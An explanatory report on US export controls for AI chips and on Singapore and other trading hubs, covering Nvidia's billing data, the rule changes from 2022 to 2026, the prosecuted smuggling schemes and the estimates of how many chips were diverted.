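# Trading hubs and the enforcement of AI chip export controls: Singapore and other re-export states

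## Trading hubs and the controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and much of the trade in those chips passes through states that use few of them. Singapore is the best-known example. In the three months to 27 October 2024, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $7.7 billion of the $35.1 billion revenue of Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. Only customers in the United States accounted for more, according to *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's quarterly accounts. But Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament on 18 February 2025 that deliveries to the country came to less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025).

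A trading hub, or entrepôt, is a state whose companies buy, bill for or forward far more goods than are used there. On one view, a hub weakens the controls, because a buyer the US government would refuse can order through a local company and send the chips on, while the hub's government may have no legal duty to stop this. On the other view, a hub can help enforce the controls, because orders, invoices and shipping papers collect in one well-run jurisdiction whose officials can check them if they choose.

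Both readings came up in the Singapore parliament that day. Jamus Lim, a member for Sengkang, asked how the government would repair the damage from US claims that Singapore was a hub for illicit chip shipments to blacklisted Chinese AI firms. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, replied that Singapore's trade is three times its gross domestic product and that a gap between billing and delivery is normal for such an economy. The immediate worry was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had impressed the industry a few weeks earlier. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reported in March that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Nvidia had indicated that it did not think DeepSeek had broken the controls (Heijmans, 2025).

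### From chip designer to data centre

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Customers rarely buy one alone. Server makers build AI servers by mounting several GPUs, typically eight, in a chassis with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Some newer systems come as a whole cabinet, or rack, of 72 GPUs. A controlled chip is an AI chip, or a server containing one, that needs a US licence for some destinations or users.

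US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840, close to the 15,832 in the hardware comparison of the National Law Review (2026). The later B200 has a TPP of 36,000. Because TPP can be added up across machines, a regulator can rate a whole data centre with one number. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, and a rack of 72 B200s has about 2.6 million.

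Several companies stand between Nvidia, which designs the chips, and the people who use their computing power. Contract factories called foundries, chiefly in Taiwan, make the chips. Nvidia then sells them to what it calls direct customers. These include server makers, which sell under their own brand or build to order for other firms; distributors, which resell; and system integrators, which assemble and install complete systems. Cloud providers, other businesses and public bodies mostly buy through these direct customers, though some buy from Nvidia and use an integrator only for assembly. Direct sales are quite concentrated, with three direct customers each bringing in 12% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024. There are more firms further down the chain, which makes it harder to know them all.

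A freight forwarder books the transport and prepares the customs papers but never owns the goods. The data centre operator is the last firm in the chain, and may run the servers for itself or rent them out. Renting allows remote access, in which someone uses the chips over a network from another country without importing anything. Each firm in the chain tends to know only its own supplier and customer. Nvidia may never deal with the company that ends up running the server, and the forwarder may know little more than an address.

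### The terms, applied to one shipment

Suppose a server maker in California sells 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a trading company in Singapore. The trading company says they are for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, and signs an end-user statement, a written declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. The server maker sends its invoice to Singapore, which makes Singapore the billing location. The servers may go there too, or they may fly straight to Malaysia, in which case Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect them.

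Servers flown from California to Malaysia are an export to Malaysia, even if the aircraft lands in Singapore first. The *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, treats goods that will pass through one country on the way to another as exports to the second. The servers are in transit if they stay on board during the stop, and transshipped if a forwarder moves them to a truck for the last stretch.

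If the trading company instead takes delivery in Singapore as the stated destination, stores the servers for two months, and then finds a customer in Johor, the second leg is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. It may need its own US licence. The servers can follow the same route as a shipment that was bound for Johor from the start, but US law distinguishes the two by where the goods were bound when they were first shipped.

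Once the servers are in Johor, the operator might sell them to another company there. The servers don't cross a border, but BIS calls such a sale a "transfer (in-country)", which means a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The sale can require a licence, just as an export can.

Diversion is the delivery of controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared or permitted. If a trading company declares that servers are going to Johor, flying them to Shenzhen is diversion. So is handing them to an undeclared user in Johor, even if every customs form at the border was accurate. The trading company may have planned the diversion before it signed the end-user statement, or it may have acted honestly and a later buyer broke the promise. An investigator who finds an empty rack in Johor still has to work out which of these happened.

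### How US law reaches goods abroad

In the Shenzhen version, a Singapore company sends goods from Southeast Asia to a Chinese buyer, and no American has to take part in that leg. The United States still claims authority over it because US rules apply to the goods wherever they go. BIS claims jurisdiction over everything inside the United States, including goods in transit, and over US-origin goods anywhere. The rules also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, generally 25% for most destinations and 10% for the few under the strictest embargoes.

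These tests could still miss an AI chip, since a foundry in Taiwan may fabricate it and a factory in Asia may build it into a server without either ever entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule fills the gap. It has two branches, and either is enough:

- The item is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software, for instance design software.
- The item comes from a plant that is the direct product of such technology or software, or that has a major component of which this is true. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.

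Advanced foundries rely heavily on American design tools and machinery, so the second branch in particular is very broad. For AI chips, BIS also requires that the item fall in a listed class of advanced chips or computers, and that the company know the item is going to a destination the rule covers. A chip that meets all the conditions is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the user.

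US law authorises BIS to carry out post-shipment verification abroad, which means inspecting goods after delivery to confirm that their location and holder match the paperwork. But BIS regulations require its officers to act with due care in a foreign country and, as far as possible, to follow the host government's laws. In practice, an inspector in Singapore or Johor depends a good deal on local goodwill. Under the same regulations, obeying one country's law does not excuse a company from obeying the other's, so a Singapore trader could commit a US offence with a shipment that breaks no Singapore rule.

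That last possibility arises because the chip controls are unilateral, meaning the United States set them alone. Multilateral controls are agreed by many states or by the UN Security Council. Singapore enforces multilateral controls through its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, whose list follows four international groupings, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and goods with both civil and military uses. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) states that the government has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but that it expects companies to take them into account and its customs service helps foreign investigators as far as Singapore law permits.

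Balakrishnan defended this position by pointing out that some 200 countries could each issue their own export measures. The point is fair in principle, and a small state that trades with both the United States and China has good reason to want a rule it can apply to everyone. It is less persuasive for AI chips, where only one country's list is in dispute. The ministers seem to have recognised this, since they promised to act against companies that use deception and false declarations to evade controls that apply to them. It is less clear than the speeches suggest whether Singapore law gives them sufficient grounds to do so.

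### How the rules have changed since 2022

Whether the imaginary shipment is lawful depends largely on when it takes place. The controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS announced licence requirements for sending advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. It said it was concerned that such chips train AI models useful for weapons and surveillance. BIS gave the industry little notice, later explaining that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Companies complained that only a few specialists could follow the rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or turn away legitimate trade. BIS disagreed that so few people could follow it, but simplified some of the text. The 2022 rule mattered for the Johor order only if the servers went on to China.

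In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more groups of countries that Washington regards as security or missile-technology risks (BIS 2023). It also began requiring a licence for sales to any buyer that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company had its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever the chips were going. Applications for those buyers faced a presumption of denial, so officials would start from refusal. Malaysia was not in the new groups, so an ordinary Malaysian customer in Johor could still buy without a licence, but a Johor customer with a parent company in Beijing needed one. An end-user statement that named the Johor subsidiary but omitted its parent would have concealed little of legal importance in September 2023, but by the end of that year it would have concealed a licence requirement.

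The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, tried to manage chip exports country by country across the whole world. It had three tiers:

- Tier One held 18 countries, close partners of the United States, with the freest access.
- Tier Two held about 150, including Singapore and Malaysia. Each faced a national cap on the chips it could import. Chips for companies with "verified end user" status did not count towards the cap; this status came in a universal form, meant for the large American cloud companies, and a national form for local firms.
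- The last tier held the arms-embargoed countries, for which the presumption of denial stayed in place.

Each customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The hypothetical shipment comes to roughly 12.7 million TPP, so a customer could have bought two such lots in a year without a licence, but not a third. A buyer who wanted more would have had a motive to split the order among several companies. Tan told parliament that Washington had not said what a country must do to rise from Tier Two to Tier One.

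In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with most of it. The National Law Review describes this as a rescission, but the change was more to enforcement than to the text of the regulations. On 7 April 2026 the regulations still applied the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to "any location worldwide", the scope that the Diffusion Rule had introduced. A trader in a hub who read only the official code would have thought the rules were stricter than those BIS was applying.

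The next change loosened the controls further, this time for sales to China itself. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H100 and its successor, the H200. Under the conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before they leave.

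The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and for transfers within a country. The California server maker therefore now has some chance of approval if it applies to ship its H100s directly to Shenzhen, while the Singapore trader who applies to forward identical machines from a warehouse should expect a refusal.

A later interpretation of the rules can cast doubt on the legality of past exports. The 2023 rule barred chips destined "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not state whether that covered a Chinese company renting servers in Johor. Many in the trade assumed that it did not, and data centres grew up in Southeast Asia partly to serve such tenants. In a rule posted on 16 November 2026, BIS maintains that the ban has covered data centres used mainly by such companies since 2023. The National Law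 Review calls this retroactive. If BIS is right, some servers needed a licence that their sellers never sought, even though the servers went to the destinations listed in their papers and nobody hid who would use them.

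## What Nvidia's Singapore billing figures measure

Until the autumn of 2025, Nvidia sorted its revenue by the country to which it sent the invoice, so a Singapore address on an invoice is weak evidence of where the chips are. Suppose an American cloud company's purchasing subsidiary in Singapore orders GPUs for the whole group. Nvidia delivers them to a factory in Taiwan, which builds them into servers and flies the servers to a data centre in Virginia. Nvidia would have recorded the sale as Singapore revenue, although the hardware never entered Singapore.

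Companies have ordinary reasons to buy through a single office, which can negotiate, pay and keep records for subsidiaries in many countries. Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists tax efficiency, logistics and regulatory strategy as common motives, though Nvidia has not disclosed which apply to its customers.

Readers have often mistaken Nvidia's billings to Singapore for deliveries there. In late 2023 Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, wrote that Nvidia was shipping a surprising amount to Singapore, and that the country had spent $600 per head on Nvidia chips in one quarter, against $60 in the United States. If the chips almost always went elsewhere, as Nvidia has since stated, the per-head figure does not measure Singapore's own demand for them.

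### The percentages in circulation

The percentages cited for Singapore billing vary, partly because they cover different periods and partly because they are shares of different totals. The amounts below come from Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to October 2024 and its annual report for the year to January 2025. The last column shows Singapore billing as a percentage of revenue from data centre computing products, the category that includes AI chips.

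| Period | Singapore billing | Share of all Nvidia revenue | Ratio to data centre computing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | $2.3 billion | 8% | 20% |
| Quarter to October 2023 | $2.7 billion | 15% | 23% |
| Year to January 2024 | $6.8 billion | 11% | 18% |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $7.7 billion | 22% | 28% |
| Nine months to October 2024 | $17.4 billion | 19% | 25% |
| Year to January 2025 | $23.7 billion | 18% | 23% |

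The 22% figure that dominated discussion in early 2025 comes from a single quarter in which Singapore's share was high. The share in the following quarter was 16%, or $6.3 billion of $39.3 billion, calculated by subtracting the nine-month figures from the annual ones.

The press also reported a figure of nearly 28%, which Tom's Hardware attributed to unnamed reports. My best guess is that it comes from the calculation in the last column, which divides the quarter's Singapore billing by data centre computing revenue alone. The result would not be a true share of that revenue, because some of the Singapore invoices may have been for gaming chips or network equipment.

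The tenfold rise in Nvidia's Singapore revenue over two years is much weaker evidence of smuggling than it first appears. Revenue grew faster there than anywhere else (Fortune, 2025), and US controls began during the first of those years. But Nvidia's data centre computing revenue grew ninefold over the same period, so Singapore billing stayed at around a fifth of it. Large companies that already invoiced through Singapore and then bought AI chips in large quantities would produce this pattern, but so would a smuggling trade that grew with the market.

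### Where the rest of the chips went

Tan See Leng said deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024, or less than about $351 million. Nvidia billed $7.7 billion to Singapore that quarter, so more than $7.3 billion of that, at least 95%, was for goods delivered elsewhere. The share is higher still if Nvidia sent some of the invoices for Singapore deliveries to other countries. For the full year, Nvidia puts shipments to Singapore below 2% of revenue, which means at least 89% of the year's Singapore billing was for goods delivered elsewhere.

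In the same debate, Balakrishnan said more loosely that 22% of sales were booked to entities with operations in Singapore and that "only 1% physically came". A listener could take that as 1% of the 22%, or about $77 million, but Tan was clear that his own 1% figure referred to Nvidia's whole revenue. In CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*, Tan says the chips that do arrive are used mainly by major enterprises and the Singapore government.

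Lim, an opposition member, did not dispute the delivery figure. According to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, he attributed the gap to legitimate accounting practices and rules of origin rather than fraud, but warned that the headline "imbalance" could still hurt Singapore by inviting commercial action by other countries. He gave Singapore's figure as about $7 billion for the nine months to October 2024, below China's $12 billion, but $7 billion is close to the figure for the last quarter alone. The nine-month figure was $17.4 billion, which fits the 20% he also cited and puts Singapore well ahead of China.

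The muddle doesn't affect Lim's argument, which Balakrishnan didn't really answer. Balakrishnan called the gap normal and said the important question was whether companies were using Singapore to evade controls. Lim had also asked whether the foreign ministry had a formal way to review trade decisions with diplomatic consequences, and Balakrishnan did not say. Both men spoke of transshipment, which is the wrong word for most of this trade because the goods never enter Singapore.

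The government had only Nvidia's account of where the chips went. *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips*, issued by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry on 1 February 2025, relayed the company's explanation that many American and European customers use their Singapore entities to buy chips for products destined for the United States and other Western countries. Because the explanation covers only "many" customers, it does not rule out other customers or destinations. When Tan cited "our checks" in parliament later that month, he was referring to what had entered Singapore, and he did not claim that anyone had traced the other shipments to their final destinations.

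The US inquiry concerned one suspected buyer, DeepSeek, rather than all of Nvidia's Singapore billings. According to Fortune, DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, say they acquired A100 and H800 processors before the United States restricted them. The restrictions on the A100 took effect in October 2022 and those on the H800 a year later, so by that account the purchases were lawful.

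According to the ministry, Nvidia said there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any export-controlled products from Singapore. That is a belief about a single route, and because Nvidia sells largely through server makers and distributors, it could have said this in good faith and still been wrong. The billing figures can't show whether Nvidia was right, since a diverted batch worth $100 million would have been about 1.3% of one quarter's Singapore billing.

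In August 2025 Nvidia made the firmer claim that over 99% of the controlled data centre computing revenue billed to Singapore in the second quarter and first half of its fiscal 2026 came from orders by US-based customers. Singapore's share of total revenue in the second quarter was again 22%, according to RCR Wireless News' *Nvidia says two customers represented 39% of revenue in Q2*, and Fortune (2025) put the amount at $10.1 billion. Wccftech took the 99% claim to mean that chips were not going from Singapore to China.

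That conclusion doesn't follow, because the claim covers the six months to July 2025, not the period when DeepSeek would have been buying. It also gives the customer's home country, not the place of delivery. An American server maker counts as a US-based customer no matter who ends up with its servers, and the servers in Singapore's fraud prosecutions came from two American makers, Dell and Super Micro, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

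### After the Singapore line disappeared

In its accounts for the quarter to 26 October 2025, Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of by billing location. It said that billing location often reflected a central invoicing office, and that headquarters gave a better picture. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 report, for the year to 25 January 2026, uses the new method and has no line for Singapore. The United States, Taiwan and China make up 98% of revenue, and any customers with headquarters in Singapore fall under "other". The old series therefore ends in July 2025, and outsiders cannot extend it.

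The change did produce some new evidence, because Nvidia recalculated earlier periods. For the quarter to October 2024 the two methods compare as follows.

| Region | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $14.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Singapore | $7.7 billion | included in "other" |
| China, including Hong Kong | $5.4 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $5.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
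| Other | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion |

Customers headquartered outside the United States, China and Taiwan brought in only $1.1 billion, so at least $6.6 billion of the $7.7 billion billed to Singapore must have come from companies headquartered in those three places. This supports the general claim that foreign companies used Singapore as an invoicing address.

Nvidia's revenue figures by customer headquarters give weaker support to the idea that nearly all the customers billed in Singapore were Western. The new method adds $4.8 billion to the American line and $2.7 billion to the Chinese line. These are net changes, so they don't show which of the old lines the money came from. But Nvidia must have billed at least $2.7 billion of Chinese companies' orders outside China. The old "other" line could include at most $2.0 billion of that, so at least $0.7 billion was billed in Singapore, the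 United States or Taiwan. The Singapore share is unknown. The gap between the two figures for China was wider in the quarter to April 2025, when revenue was $5.5 billion by billing location, according to a chart from Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region* (2025), and $9.7 billion by headquarters, according to Nvidia's later accounts.

None of this is evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy gaming chips and, for much of the period, AI chips that Nvidia had made less powerful to stay within US limits. Customers with headquarters in China may also take delivery in other countries. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, such customers accounted for $4.6 billion of Nvidia's revenue, but the company reported no shipments to China of data centre chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

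### The records that would settle it

Both methods cover only Nvidia's sales to its direct customers. In the imaginary order of 100 servers for Johor, Nvidia's customer is the California server maker, which invoices a Singapore trading company. If Nvidia invoiced the server maker in California, the chips would count as American revenue under either method. The trading company could then fly every server to Shenzhen without adding to Nvidia's reported Singapore revenue. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show how much diversion is happening. Estimating how many chips smugglers have moved requires other evidence.

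The 22% figure shows that large buyers place a great deal of business through companies in Singapore. Those companies hold orders, invoices and contracts, and Singapore's investigators can reach the companies even when the chips are out of reach. The figure is therefore more useful for locating records than for locating chips.

Nvidia knows more about its end customers than it publishes, but it may know less than one would expect. It estimates that 86% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the quarter to October 2025 was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia says its figures for indirect customers, who buy through server makers and distributors, are estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources.

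Delivery addresses would be the quickest way to check where the chips billed to Singapore went. Nvidia has them for the chips it ships, and server makers have them for finished machines. An auditor with both sets could work out how much of the billing was for chips sent to Virginia and how much was for chips sent to Johor. But an address shows only the declared destination, and someone planning to divert chips will declare a plausible one.

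Customs data can show the later legs, because an export declaration in one country should match an import record in the next. Singapore has this data only for goods that cross its own territory, so for most of the $7.7 billion it would need cooperation from the exporting and importing countries. Even matching records don't show who used the servers after they cleared customs.

Serial numbers would link the paperwork to the machines. If a server maker records which GPUs went into which server, and for which order, an inspector can compare that list with the hardware in the data centre. The inspector still needs permission to enter, and has to read the numbers from the GPUs as well as the label on the case, since a label is easy to move to another machine.

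## How controlled chips are diverted through a third country

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the group set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors after the real servers had left for China. One defendant and a broker allegedly put serial-number stickers on some of the replicas before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department.

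A diverted server has usually passed through several companies and two or more countries before it is inspected, and most of them have kept some record of it. Investigators built their cases from those records, so the court papers describe the records in fair detail. Apart from a few guilty pleas, the accounts in those papers are still allegations.

### The stages and the records they leave

| Stage | Company that could notice | State that could notice | Record |
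|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer in a permitted country orders servers | Server maker | Buyer's home state | Purchase order, company registration |
| The buyer names a false end user | Server maker | United States, if the sale needs a licence | End-user statement |
| The server maker or dealer sells and ships | Seller, banks | United States | Invoice, export filing, payment |
| A forwarder takes the goods | Forwarder, warehouse | State of delivery | Air waybill, packing list, warehouse receipt |
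| The servers move on to China | Forwarder, carrier | State of delivery, China | Export declaration, import record |
| An undeclared user installs them | Resellers in China | China | Purchase contract, public tender |

The first stage would have looked like ordinary trade to authorities in the Southeast Asian company's home state, since a local firm was buying computers. The manufacturer, Super Micro, was better placed to ask why that firm needed so many. But prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, directed the firm's executives to place the orders.

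Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the goods. But BIS guidance requires sellers to inquire when they encounter "red flags", and they cannot escape this duty by avoiding the information. A company's recent founding can be a red flag. Prosecutors in Los Angeles, who link ALX Solutions to GPU smuggling, point out that the firm was founded shortly after the licence requirement began.

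The next step is the end-user statement. Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a server dealer near Los Angeles, allegedly gave manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. Sales to those two countries needed no licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), so the papers only had to satisfy the manufacturers' staff. Singapore's fraud prosecutions are also based on false statements to server makers about the end user.

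U.S. agencies first get direct information about a shipment when it is exported. The exporter or its forwarder must file the shipment's details electronically before it leaves, and BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can all read the filing. But the filing is no more reliable than the end-user statement it is based on.

Payments are harder to reconcile with a false account of where the chips are going. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, ALX received no money from the companies to which it supposedly exported. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies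 between January and October 2024. That is odd because a shipping company normally moves goods for their owner and does not pay for them. Such mismatches are hard to catch because banks see only the transfers and customs officers see only the shipping papers.

Forwarders physically handle the goods. ALX sent a shipment in December 2024, and at least 20 before it, to shipping and forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A company that only moves goods is an unlikely end user for AI chips, and anyone who checked the consignee's line of business could have seen this. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for the journey to China. Its staff would have been among the best witnesses in the chain, but a forwarder that earns fees from the trade has little reason to report it.

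Officials in the country of delivery may sometimes know more about a diversion than the United States does. In one Earthmade transaction, a packing list showed 27 H100 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The Los Angeles Times does not explain why he wrote or what the official did. If the account is right, the official was told of the diversion, probably well before American prosecutors learned of it.

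China's records of imports from a third country sometimes disagree with that country's export records. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a September 2026 analysis which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, which seems about right, because part of the gap could arise without fraud. Import statistics usually go by where goods were made and export statistics by their declared destination, so servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could be counted differently by the two countries. The comparison takes little effort, and either government could make it for individual shipments.

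States sometimes intercept the goods, as when Taiwan's coast guard seized 56 servers in May 2026. Prosecutors allege that the same network had already sent 74 others to China, and they have indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Taiwan has not yet aligned its export controls with those of the United States, so its prosecutors rely on other local offences and have charged the manager with forgery and breach of trust. Nvidia says it investigated and found no indication that its employee knew of the alleged diversion.

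Once the servers are in China, neither the United States nor the hub can normally see them, though some purchases appear in public records. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records for restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026) identified three routes, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes. Those institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that it believes went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. These sums are much smaller than those in the indictments, but they are best read as a minimum because C4ADS could count only chips that the documents identified.

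An inspection can still catch a diversion after it happens, but BIS may lack an up-to-date inventory to check against. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the agency's licence and export records show only cumulative shipments, and that its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Inspectors then have to take much on trust. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the Commerce Department's visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors' and hosts' credentials against a list submitted in advance, look for tampered labels, and test whether the machines work.

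### The American criminal cases

By 16 November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into alleged semiconductor smuggling, according to a government statement summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Five cases with published details follow.

| Case | Alleged route or method | Alleged amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles, August 2025 | Forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars, October 2022 to July 2025 | Two people charged; no pleas at the first hearing |
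| Hao Global, Texas, October 2025 | False shipping records and shell transactions | At least $160 million, October 2024 to May 2025 | Company and founder pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro associates, New York, March 2026 | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought in 2024 and 2025, at least $510 million of servers diverted in spring 2025 | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one defendant yet to appear |
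| Zheng, Kelly and English | Thailand | Millions of dollars of chips sought | Three people charged |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles, October 2026 | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million, 2023 to 2024 | Owner arrested on 1 October 2026 |

In the Texas case, the first of these to produce an admission, Hao Global and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawfully exporting H100 and H200 chips. Investigators say more than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the operation, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Hsu was on bond awaiting sentence and two other people were in custody when the US Department of Justice published *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, which covers the Thai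 route, prosecutors allege that the three defendants tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company.

Prosecutors filed the indictment in the Super Micro case on 17 March 2026, and a court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against either of them. Super Micro is not a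 defendant and says it is cooperating. It also says an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

The Southeast Asian company's purchases from the manufacturer totalled $2.5 billion over two years, a figure that press reports often give as the value of what this group smuggled. Prosecutors specifically describe the diversion of at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that "massive quantities" went to China, so the total diverted probably lies between the two figures, but their summary of the indictment does not give it.

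The Earthmade case began with an indictment on 29 September 2026. Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold the equipment to the Chinese government. No plea had been reported when he was arrested, and the Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment.

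### Estimates of how many chips get through

Criminal cases cover only the diversion that investigators have found, so estimates of the total depend on assumptions about the rest. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, combined public evidence with a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were diverted in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives their central estimate as 140,000.

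Part of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call this data "patchy and likely unreliable" (CNAS 2025). Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can advertise the same batch.

Expansión also cites a figure of 276,000 chips for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank. The figure is a modelling assumption equal to 4% of the chips American designers planned to produce.

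A more recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), covers a longer period and puts the total smuggled to China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. The median could therefore mean 660,000 H100s or about 290,000 B200s. CNAS counted every chip as one regardless of type, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

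Epoch started with the diversions that appear in indictments and investigative reporting, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. The low end of its range is about the same as the documented total, so it leaves almost no room for undetected smuggling unless some of the documented chips never reached China. According to Diario TI, the result depends heavily on how much smuggling went undetected and how many of the documented chips reached China.

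Epoch counts only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out remote access to chips elsewhere. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the published weights of leading Chinese models that they were trained on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. That shows the developers had access to the chips, but the chips could have been in a rented data centre outside China, as Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. He also credits Epoch with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, which is above the top of Epoch's own published range, so the Epoch report is the safer source.

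In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in three months. It based the estimate on contracts and people with knowledge of the deals, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Contracts are better evidence than marketplace listings, but the figure covers only those three months, and some of the chips may have entered China earlier.

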